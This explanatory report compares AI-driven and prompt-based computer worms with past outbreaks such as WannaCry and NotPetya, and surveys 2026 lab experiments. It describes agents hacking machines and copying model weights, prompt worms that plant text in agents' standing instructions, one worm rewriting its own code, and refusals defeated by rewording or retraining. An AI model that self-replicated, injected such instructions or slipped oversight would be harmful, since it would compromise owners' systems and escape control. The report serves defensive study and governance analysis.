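# Self-propagating AI malware: whether it can be governed like other software threats, and where insurance analogies fail

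## What a computer worm is and how software threats are governed now

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. Worms have spread on the internet since 1988, and the worst have disrupted hospitals, ports and shipping lines within hours. An AI worm is a newer kind that spreads using a language model, the technology behind chatbots. In June 2026 a group based mainly at the University of Toronto reported that it had built a working laboratory prototype that examines each machine it meets and works out an attack to suit it (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The group has not released the code. Software companies, police, courts and insurers have had almost four decades to learn how to deal with ordinary worms, but it is unclear how much of that practice would work against an AI worm.

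### Terms

The usual definition of a worm goes back to Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who analyzed the first worm to cause havoc on the internet. In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) wrote that a worm runs by itself and can send a fully working copy of itself to other machines. A virus adds itself to another program and does nothing until that program runs. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, use a slightly broader definition that includes the email worms of the 1990s and 2000s, many of which needed the recipient to open an attachment. Worms that spread without human action are more dangerous because they can cross a company's network in minutes.

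Most worms get into a machine through a flaw in its software. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw to gain access. The payload is the part of the malware that does the intended harm, for instance by encrypting the owner's files. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw. It protects a machine only after the vendor has written it and the machine's owner has installed it, and both steps take time. A zero-day flaw is one that the vendor does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Attackers can also get in without a software flaw, for instance by logging in with a guessed or stolen password, which a patch cannot prevent.

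An AI-driven worm uses a language model to work out an attack for each machine it encounters. The Toronto prototype runs on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A harness, which is software around the model, gives it memory, tools and a sequence of tasks. The harness matters a good deal because a model small enough to run on one graphics processor contains less information about hacking than the largest commercial models do. Guan and colleagues attribute much of their prototype's ability to a harness that supplies the technical facts the model lacks.

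A prompt worm, by contrast, is a piece of text that makes one AI assistant or agent pass the same text on to others. For example, an email might contain hidden instructions. An assistant that sorts its owner's inbox reads the email, treats the instructions as a command and copies them into its replies, which other people's assistants then read. The text doesn't have to break into a computer in the ordinary sense, because the assistant already has permission to read and send mail. The term "AI worm" covers both kinds, but a defence against one may do nothing against the other.

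### The Morris worm, 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a self-copying program appeared on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and research laboratories. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, wrote the program, and a US court later convicted him. The program could enter a machine in four ways, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

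Two of them were software flaws. Sendmail, a program that delivered email, had a debugging option that let a remote sender supply commands in place of a recipient's address. Fingerd, which answered requests for information about a computer's users, did not check whether its input would fit in the memory reserved for it, and the worm broke in by sending too much. The other two ways in exploited users' habits. Many users kept lists of "trusted" computers that could connect to theirs without a password, so the worm could spread from an infected machine to those that trusted it. The worm also guessed passwords. Spafford explained that this was easy because the encrypted passwords were in a file that anyone could read, so the program could encrypt a list of likely words and look for matches without a single failed login.

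The worm infected the same machines repeatedly until some had no capacity left for other work, but it destroyed no files. Nobody knows how many machines it reached. The press reported 6,000, a figure extrapolated to the whole network from an estimate that a tenth of the computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

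Patches ended the outbreak. By 5 a.m. on Thursday, less than 12 hours after it began, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had sent out initial steps to halt the spread, and by that night they had posted repairs for both flaws. Most sites were clean by Friday evening. Many had disconnected from the internet, which protected them but delayed the instructions they needed. More than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches to their customers. GAO blamed much of the confusion on the lack of an organisation responsible for security across the internet. Government agencies and other groups later set up emergency response centres.

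### WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry used a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. The US National Security Agency had written EternalBlue, an exploit for this flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Microsoft had already released a patch, announced in *MS17-010* (2017) on 14 March, 59 days before WannaCry struck on 12 May. The worm could therefore spread without a zero-day flaw, on machines whose owners had not installed the update.

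Each computer infected with the WannaCry worm tried random internet addresses, looking for others that would answer on a file-sharing service, and broke into those where a flaw in that service had not been fixed. The worm encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the official British inquiry, put the total at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, the worm locked 34 hospital trusts out of devices, and another 46 reported disruption, often because they had switched off their own systems as a precaution. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

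The inquiry showed why the patch had not helped. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had told hospitals in March and April to install it but had no power to make them do so, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had assessed security at 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so machines too old for the March patch explain only a small part of the outbreak. Even unpatched organisations could have kept the worm out by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet.

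Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped the WannaCry worm by luck, as he described in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, written as MalwareTech (2017). When he ran a copy of the worm in a test environment, he saw it try to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain to count infections, as he routinely did with such addresses, and learned only in the early evening that this had switched the worm off. WannaCry tried to reach that domain before doing anything else and continued only if the attempt failed, so registering the domain made it quit.

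According to Hutchins, the attackers wanted to hide from researchers like him. Some test environments answer every web request, including requests for domains that do not exist, so the malware could treat an answer from a nonexistent domain as a sign that it was being studied. Every copy checked the same fixed domain, so registering that domain made every copy behave as if it were under study. Halstead and Righetti report that this halted the attack seven hours after it began. The domain gave no protection against a new version, and MalwareTech warned that the attackers could simply remove the check and try again.

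### NotPetya, June 2017

The NotPetya attack, which the US government has attributed to the Russian military, came six weeks later. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program, and used the program's updates to deliver the malware to customers. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017), the US government's alert on the attack, dates the break-in to 14 April at the latest.

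Once inside a network, NotPetya spread in two ways. It used EternalBlue and a related exploit, EternalRomance. The March patch blocked both, and by 27 June it had been available for 105 days. NotPetya also collected login details from an infected machine's memory and used them, with Windows's own administration tools, to enter the next machine. CISA judged this second method more effective in most cases. It worked on patched computers too, so a single unpatched or wrongly trusted machine could expose a well-kept network.

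Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs how quickly NotPetya spread through the Danish shipping company Maersk. A server in the company's Ukrainian office downloaded the infected update on 22 June. An administrator logged in to that server on 26 June, leaving behind credentials that the malware could use. The next day NotPetya spread through the company's network in seven minutes and disabled its computers worldwide within about an hour. Staff and outside experts took three days to work out fully what had happened. Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. NotPetya displayed a ransom note, but CISA's analysts found no link between the identification number it showed each victim and the key that had encrypted the files, so paying was pointless.

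On the day of the attack, Microsoft (2017) saw infections on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and traced others to 64 more countries. Over 70 percent of the affected machines were in Ukraine, according to Microsoft findings reported by Channel Post MEA, a trade publication. The outbreak then ended, apparently by design, since Microsoft also found that the malware limited the time it had to spread before it restarted each computer. Some victims and bystanders also protected themselves by cutting connections. ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks* quotes a Microsoft security executive who recalled having "seconds to make the decision". The two 2017 worms stopped because one contained a mistake and the other had a time limit that its makers had chosen, not because the world had finished patching.

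### Who does what against software threats

Several groups, rather than a single authority, govern malware. Each has its own powers, and the three outbreaks show most of these groups in action.

Vendors normally write patches only for products they still support. On the day of WannaCry, however, Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) announced a free patch for Windows XP and other retired systems, a step the company called "highly unusual". The owner of a machine is responsible for installing patches, and patching failed at that step in 2017.

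Each organisation's security staff, and the firms and agencies that advise them, try to detect intrusions and isolate the affected machines. Much detection relies on signatures, which are patterns that mark known malicious traffic. Many of the signatures that caught WannaCry also caught NotPetya, a later worm, because the two behaved alike and shared an exploit. CISA could therefore point organisations to existing signatures after NotPetya.

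Police and courts act against the people who run malware and the servers they depend on. A week after NotPetya, Ukrainian police seized the servers of M.E.Doc's developer. The interior ministry said the raid had prevented a second stage of the attack, RFE/RL reported. The operators were harder to reach. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced indictments over NotPetya and other attacks more than three years after NotPetya, and all six defendants lived in Russia.

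Liability law can shift some of a victim's losses to those responsible. A victim may be able to sue the attacker, a software supplier or a company whose carelessness let the malware through. The prospect of paying damages gives each of them a reason to take care, but the threat of a lawsuit is weak against someone who cannot be identified, is beyond the reach of the courts or has no money.

Insurers spread part of the remaining risk. They pool the premiums that policyholders pay for cover and use the pool to pay those who suffer a loss. They also buy reinsurance, which is insurance against their own large losses. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy, and the exclusion for acts of war led to court disputes between NotPetya's victims and their insurers. Pooling works best when losses are independent, so that a loss to one policyholder doesn't make a loss to another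 more likely. NotPetya's losses were not independent, because it struck companies in dozens of countries on the same day.

Each of these tools rests on an assumption about the threat. Patches and signatures work best against a fixed exploit. Guan and colleagues argue that patching has so far been enough to interrupt worms because each one exploited a finite set of flaws chosen in advance. This describes WannaCry better than NotPetya, which could spread without a software flaw once it had a password. Criminal law and most of liability law require an operator within reach, or at least a control point, meaning a person, company or machine that can stop the spread alone. Hutchins's domain was the control point for WannaCry. The Toronto group built its prototype to have none, running the model on machines the worm has captured. Insurance depends on losses not all occurring at once.

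Anyone who hopes to govern AI worms with existing tools needs to know which of those tools depend on a fixed exploit, a reachable operator or independent losses, and what happens to each of them when that assumption fails.

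## How AI worms spread, and what experiments have shown

An AI-driven worm must find computing power for its language model, whereas a prompt worm uses the model each assistant already runs on. Researchers have built both kinds in laboratories, mostly in 2026, and measured how often they succeed. The worms spread, but the test networks had weaker defences than most real ones, and each experiment simplified or left out part of the infection cycle.

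### One cycle of an AI-driven worm

The cycle starts on a machine the attacker already controls. From there the worm searches the network for other machines and notes what software each one runs. An ordinary worm such as WannaCry also scans other machines, but only for the flaw its exploit targets. An AI-driven worm passes its observations to a language model, which suggests where the machine might be weak, such as an outdated program, a badly chosen setting or an unchanged default password.

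Next the worm tries to break into the machine. The model proposes an attack, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. If the attack failed, the model can correct a mistake or choose another approach. The first successful attack may give the worm only the rights of an ordinary user, so it often has to exploit a second flaw to become administrator and take full control.

Once the worm has enough control of a machine, it installs a copy of itself. The harness needs other software to run, and machines differ in what they already have installed. In some experiments, installation caused more failures than the break-in.

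Unlike older worms, the copy also needs a working language model. A model's weights (its parameters) can take up more than a hundred gigabytes, and running them at a useful speed normally requires a powerful graphics processor. A worm that copies the weights to every machine it captures can run only on machines with such a processor. It can reach more machines if it installs the model on the powerful ones and has copies on other machines send queries to them. It might also split one model across many cheap devices. Once a copy can reach a model, it starts looking for new machines, while the original carries on.

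### A week inside a simulated company

Guan and colleagues tested most of this cycle at once. They built a company network of 33 virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which ran various versions of Linux and Windows and represented servers, office computers and small connected devices. They gave each machine at least one weakness from public lists of those that attackers use in practice. Some were catalogued software flaws, including the one WannaCry used, and others were mistakes such as default passwords. The worm started on one machine with no information about the network and ran for seven days without human help. The team repeated the experiment 15 times.

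On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4. It therefore took over 70 percent of the 33 machines and copied itself to 62 percent. The paper says it took over 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws found. Copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven in two of the runs. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, so the researchers did not trust its records alone and also checked each machine directly for signs of a takeover and a running copy.

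Single attempts were much less reliable than one would expect from these totals. The worm identified the planted flaw in 82 percent of attempts, but only 44 percent of its exploitation attempts succeeded. In about two thirds of the failures, the model chose the right flaw and a suitable method but then wrote faulty code, misused a tool or lost track partway through a longer attack. In another quarter, it recognised the type of flaw but couldn't find which part of the machine had it. It had the most trouble with websites, Windows machines and attacks that relied on passwords, where its success rates were between 34 and 49 percent.

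Repeated attempts made up for much of this. When one copy failed against a difficult machine, other copies tried again, each reasoning from scratch. If every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of three would succeed would be 1 − 0.56³, or about 82 percent. This overstates the benefit because some machines were much harder than others, so the attempts were not independent. Repetition still explains how a model that fails more often than it succeeds could take over most of a network in a week.

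The worm installed a copy of itself on 88 percent of the machines it had taken over, due in large part to tools the researchers supplied. The model kept making errors when it had to write the installation commands itself, so the team gave it ready-made tools and left it to deal with the cases in which those tools failed. The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model.

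The researchers also tested the worm on three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after its model's training had ended. It gained administrator rights in 41 of 67 attempts (61 percent). For two of the three flaws, the harness gave the model a document with publicly available exploit instructions, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. On the third machine, it succeeded in 13 of 27. The worm can therefore use new exploit instructions soon after someone publishes them. The test doesn't show that it could work out an exploit from the announcement of a flaw alone.

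The network was easy to attack. Every machine had a flaw the worm could use, whereas a real network would mix such machines with well-kept ones. None ran antivirus or other software that detects intruders, nobody responded to the attack, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues chose these conditions to measure how well the worm reasons about a flaw rather than how well it finds rare targets or hides. They also left out features that would have helped it avoid detection. The 70 percent is therefore a poor guide to what a worm would do in a defended company, and could be too high or too low if a real attacker added concealment.

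The main runs also simplified how the worm obtained computing power. Five machines in the network represented computers with graphics processors, but the researchers had only 30 such processors for all their parallel experiments, so they ran the model on a shared pool outside the simulated network. When the worm captured one of the five machines, it started further copies there without having to install the model. The researchers tested installation separately on machines with real graphics processors, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent).

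Guan and colleagues argue that the pool did not increase the number of machines infected, because a copy that fails to install a model can use machines captured earlier. They accept that the pool may have made the spread look faster. Their argument holds as long as those earlier machines stay online, but none of the 15 runs tested a worm that had to run entirely on processors it had captured.

### Copying the model to each new machine

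Other researchers have focused on moving the model itself. In late 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could set up running copies of themselves on a separate file system. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded in 50 percent of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, in 90 percent. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an online critique, points to gaps in the study's statistics. The bigger limitation for understanding worms is that the models did not have to break into anything.

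In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could break into a target as well as copy itself there. They work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. They note that a later Fudan experiment, in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 70 percent of trials, also gave the model direct access to the target. Earlier tests by Black and colleagues covered skills such as obtaining computing resources and setting up a model, but scored each one separately.

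In the Palisade experiment, an AI agent had to attack a machine running a deliberately flawed web application. The flaw led to login details for the machine itself. The agent then had to copy a model and its harness across and start the model. The researchers counted a run as a success when the copied model answered a request. They tested four open-weight Qwen models from Alibaba, three Claude models from Anthropic, and three GPT models from OpenAI.

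The Claude and GPT models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and customers use the models over the internet. An agent running on one of them therefore cannot copy its own weights. In those runs the agent copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead, so the captured machine ended up with a different model from the one that led the attack.

| Model leading the attack | Weights copied | Refusals | Working copies in runs without a refusal |
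|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
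| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, had the highest rate, 81 percent. That figure measures how well a very capable agent can install another developer's model, not whether it can copy itself. Air and colleagues treat the closed models as a guide to what open-weight models may manage once they catch up. For a worm that carries its own model, the relevant figures today are the Qwen models' rates, between 0 and 33 percent.

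The rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's rate from 33 to 15 percent and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19 to 7. The higher figure is more realistic for an attacker who runs an open-weight model, because they can reword the request until the model complies or retrain it to remove the refusals. The samples are also small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 20 to 50 percent, so its tie with Qwen3.6-27B is little help in judging which of the two is better.

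Most of the recent progress has been in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every run where they did not refuse, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. The older models failed because they could not transfer the weights or could not get the copied model to respond. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 64 percent of runs without a refusal but produced a working copy in only 19 percent. Some of those later failures happened because transfers were slow or the agent filled its context window, and a better harness could probably prevent them.

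To keep spreading, a worm's copies must also be able to copy themselves. To test this, the researchers saved a successful copy made by Qwen3.5-122B and had it attack a new machine with a different flaw. It produced another working copy in 9 percent of attempts, and copies from that round succeeded in 6 percent of attempts on the next machine. If each copy had only one try, all three steps would succeed in about one in a thousand chains (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). A real worm could try again after a failure, as the Toronto prototype did.

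The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed an unbroken chain. Air and colleagues gave it one instruction on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each target had a different flaw, and nobody intervened. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working and could have continued. They describe this one chain in detail, which shows that an unbroken chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

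Security experts objected that the targets were too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and real web applications rarely store login details for the machine they run on. The instructions also named the target. Outside the laboratory, a worm would have to find machines that it can reach and break into and that have suitable graphics processors. The researchers think this search is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test it.

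Another objection is that language models are too large to spread unnoticed. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm, and that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. This is a serious problem for a worm that copies a large model to every machine. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and the machine that receives them needs two of the most powerful graphics processors. Size is less of a problem for smaller models such as Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one such processor and did better in the tests. In the Toronto design, most infected machines also never receive the model, because they send their queries to a machine that has one.

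### Small models on household devices

A worm that could run its model on cheap household electronics would not need to find powerful processors. Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated this possibility as part of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Their article, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), covers several experiments. Each experiment used different models, so the results are easy to confuse.

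The best-known experiment tested only hardware. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a version of Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, among them. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, so each did part of the calculation. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news site. A token is a word or a piece of one, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. According to the same report, the researchers set up the boxes themselves. The experiment therefore shows that such devices can run a fairly capable model, but not that a worm could set them up to do so.

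Another test measured whether a small model could get a second model running on unfamiliar hardware. The agent ran on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters and had to install Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. It succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware, ranging from a small hobbyist board to a powerful gaming processor. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task also rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Fortune). A worm that passes on notes in this way could become more reliable as it spreads, even though its model stays the same.

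Only one experiment covered the full cycle. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. It had to find the other machines, copy itself across and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models managed individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence.

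According to 华尔街见闻, however, GLM-5.2 was spreading a separate model with 8 billion parameters, not itself. The experiment therefore has the same gap as Palisade's runs with closed models, because a strong model carried out the attack and installed a weaker one. A self-sufficient worm would need the installed model to be good enough to continue the attack.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to close that gap soon. Based on how quickly models of 30 billion parameters or fewer had improved, they projected that such models would match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026. Small worms that carry their own weights might follow soon after. The projection depends on past progress continuing, and the test is simplified, so matching GLM-5.2 on it would not by itself enable a model to break into a locked device. These small worms would also be slow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI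 models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reported for The Next Web that each copy would take a day or more, and that two million infected devices would together have only about the computing power of 40 high-end graphics processors.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the study's headline in a post that Nolan quoted: "The experiment was engineered to succeed, and even then ..." Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines accessible without a login.

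Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the point about access. They call their results an upper bound for this reason and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The eight-machine test thus shows that a worm can install and start models one after another, but gives almost no evidence about whether it can break in. How much that matters depends on the device. Off-brand TV boxes are often badly protected, and Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices made up mostly of such boxes, grew to more than two million devices without using a language model. The omission would matter much more for a company's servers.

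Kurtzer's complaint that the researchers told the programs to spread is a good objection to reading the results as a sign that AI systems may soon start copying themselves of their own accord, but it matters little when a person releases a worm on purpose, because that person would give the same instruction. The Palisade and Toronto teams also told their agents what to do. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which had seen no attempts at spontaneous copying in its tests by the end of 2025, even though models' measured ability to replicate had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years.

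### How prompt worms spread

A prompt worm relies on the fact that a language model receives its owner's instructions, incoming messages and web pages as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from information.

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi gave the first demonstration of such a worm, using AI email assistants, in *Here Comes the AI Worm*. They named it Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm. It exploited retrieval-augmented generation, in which an assistant searches stored documents for relevant material before it writes. An email containing the worm's text can sit inactive in a mailbox until a search retrieves it. The assistant then copies the text into its reply, which the recipient's assistant stores.

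The test used simplified assistants that the researchers had built for the purpose. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentWorm* that the worm also never gained lasting control of an assistant, so it stopped acting once the search no longer brought up the infected email. Their own worm overcomes this limitation by targeting AI agents, which can run commands on their owners' computers, change files, browse the web and talk to other agents in group chats.

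Researchers tested AgentWorm on OpenClaw, software for running a personal AI agent, which had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions in text files, which the model reads at the start of every session and the agent can edit. AgentWorm gets an agent to add the worm's text to these instructions. The agent then treats the text as coming from its owner, obeys it after each restart and passes it on to the agents it meets. An attacker only has to send a message, share a link or publish an add-on, all of which any member of a group chat can do.

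Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, using unmodified OpenClaw with its default settings. They tested five language models and three routes of infection: a link to a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a direct message containing the worm's text. They also tested three kinds of harmful instruction, which made an agent collect information about its computer, waste computing power or fetch further orders from the attacker. Overall, 63 percent of the attacks succeeded. Add-ons were the most effective route, at 82 percent, and worked against all five models. The models otherwise differed widely, and some blocked certain harmful commands even after an attack had begun.

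The 63 percent figure measures how often an infected agent managed to infect a new one under test conditions. The infected agent could try more than once and send follow-up messages if its target hesitated, so the figure is not the chance that a single message infects an agent. It also doesn't predict how many of the 40,000 installations an outbreak would reach, which would depend on how many agents share a chat and how their owners have set them up. When the researchers turned on OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, it stopped the attack completely.

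The worm spread through chains of up to five agents before it weakened, mainly because language models tend to reword text they pass on, and after several rounds the instruction may no longer work. Links and add-ons avoid much of this problem because the agent passes on only an address or a name, and every victim fetches the same original. Defenders could block that route by removing the web page or add-on, but this would not stop a worm that spreads only through chat messages.

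To test whether the problem was limited to OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, an independently written program with additional security measures. The infection rates were similar. Both programs let an agent rewrite its own standing instructions and then trust whatever it finds there, so fixing one would not protect users of the other.

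## How far AI worms differ from ordinary malware, and how much damage they could do

An AI-driven worm differs in kind from earlier worms mainly because it works out its attacks after release. Most other differences are of degree, and some, such as the model's large size and the worm's slow spread, help defenders. The possible damage is harder to judge. A detailed estimate from 2026 concerns worms that carry one very powerful exploit, but the laboratory prototypes do not work that way.

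### Comparison trait by trait

| Trait | Conventional worm | AI-driven worm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of attack | The maker picks the exploits before release | A language model devises an attack for each machine | Kind |
| Dependence on an operator's server | Often none | None, if the model runs on captured machines | Degree |
| Size of what must be copied | Usually a few megabytes at most | Sometimes more than 100 gigabytes, where the worm installs a model | Degree |
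| Speed | Minutes or hours to cross a network | Days, in the Toronto test | Degree |
| Visibility | Repetitive traffic that signatures can match | Heavier traffic, but more varied attacks | Degree |
| Cost per infection | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Very little |
| Predictability | Anyone with a copy can find its attacks in the code | Nobody can list its attacks beforehand | Kind for its methods, degree for its effects |

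Some older worms also had several ways into a machine. The Morris worm had four. Halstead and Righetti, who work at the research organisation GovAI, also describe EternalRocks, a 2017 worm that used seven hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and Stuxnet, which carried six or seven exploits and which the United States and Israel used against Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Older malware could change itself too. Conficker, which infected about ten million computers from 2008, altered its code after release. Such changes can hide a worm from software that looks for a known pattern, but they don't get it into a machine that none of its exploits work on.

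Guan and colleagues call the older approach "encoded logic", which fails when the target is not what the attack's maker expected. Their prototype uses "generated logic", meaning that it bases its attack on what it finds and can change its plan after a failure. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made a similar distinction in Scientific American, saying that older worms could only follow their designer's instructions, whereas one with AI "can learn". The prototype learns only in the sense that it keeps notes on what it has found and tried, since its model does not change as it spreads.

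The Morris worm and WannaCry also spread without orders from a server, but the Toronto design can adapt without an operator too. In *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Page (2026) described it for Live Science as malware that makes decisions human hackers have traditionally made. Those hackers can tailor an attack to its target, but their time is expensive, so they concentrate on valuable targets. They also often work through servers that police or hosting companies can shut down. An AI-driven worm could tailor its attacks to ordinary targets too, without relying on such servers.

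Unlike older worms, this design depends on captured machines with graphics processors, because copies on weak devices cannot plan an attack without reaching one. If defenders cleaned those few machines, many copies would be unable to plan attacks until the worm captured another. A worm that used a commercial model over the internet would be even easier to stop, because the provider could close the account.

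The clearest disadvantage of AI worms is their size. Most of the Palisade agents copied Qwen3.5-122B, a 119-gigabyte model that takes about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. A conventional worm transfers in a fraction of a second at either speed.

The worm also spreads slowly once it is inside a network. NotPetya spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes, while the Toronto prototype took about five days to reach half of 33 machines. Zhou and Freeman compared the slow worm they expect on household devices to a slime mould or a swarm of fruit flies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026).

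A slow worm can still grow large. If every copy made one more copy every three days and nobody removed any, one infected device would become about two million after 21 doublings, or nine weeks. Real growth would slow as the easy targets ran out. Defenders would still have weeks to act, compared with the minutes Maersk had, provided they noticed the worm.

No experiment has shown how likely defenders are to notice an AI worm, because the Toronto prototype did not try to hide and nobody was looking for it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the results as stronger evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. Large file transfers, busy graphics processors and hundreds of model queries for each target leave traces, but a signature written to detect one generated attack may miss the next.

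AI worms and ordinary worms differ little in cost per infection. Guan and colleagues stress that a worm running on stolen computing power costs its maker nothing for each new victim, but they acknowledge that this was nearly true of earlier worms. The saving is large only compared with human hackers, who must spend time on every target.

Makers of conventional worms have often misjudged what their worms would do. The Morris worm overloaded machines by infecting them repeatedly, and NotPetya, which its makers aimed at Ukraine, also hit companies in Russia. But anyone who obtained a copy could study the code to find out how the worm attacked and what might stop it, as Hutchins did with WannaCry. A captured copy of an AI-driven worm would reveal its harness and perhaps its model, but neither the analyst nor the worm's maker would have a complete list of its attacks, because the worm would generate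 most of them as it spread.

Prompt worms are closer to the email worms of around 2000. Many of those worms mailed themselves to everyone in a victim's address book, and the largest, ILOVEYOU, infected some 50 million computers. A prompt worm also travels as a message between people who are already in contact, but an AI assistant takes the place of the person who opens the attachment. It is small and needs no processor of its own. The companies that run the assistants and their models can act against it, much as email providers did by filtering mail. Prompt worms are harder to filter, though, because the filter has to recognise harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

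### Whether the threat is new in kind

Guan and colleagues call the AI-driven worm "a fundamentally new threat", and the way earlier outbreaks ended supports them. In each case, something affected all or nearly all copies at once. Patches closed the two flaws that the Morris worm used, one web domain switched off WannaCry, and NotPetya had a built-in time limit. The copies of an AI-driven worm need not share a weakness. When a vendor patches one flaw, the worm loses one route and can look for others. Each captured machine with a graphics processor can support other copies, so seizing one machine doesn't stop the rest.

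Organisations may also install patches too late. WannaCry struck 59 days after the release of the patch that would have kept it out. The Toronto prototype could use attack instructions for flaws published after its model's training had ended. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm able to do this within days of publication could outpace many organisations. A company that installs every patch within a month could still be exposed to such a worm for most of that month.

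Sceptics reply that attackers have easier ways to profit from AI. Watkins, an expert quoted by Live Science, thinks that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, needs too much computing power to feasibly replicate itself at present. Watkins thinks criminals are more likely to use AI agents to speed up their existing attacks. The objection about computing power applies less to the Toronto design, whose model runs on a single graphics processor.

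Recorded misuse supports the sceptics' view of what attackers do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused its Claude models. The company says AI lets attackers work faster and attack more targets with fewer resources.

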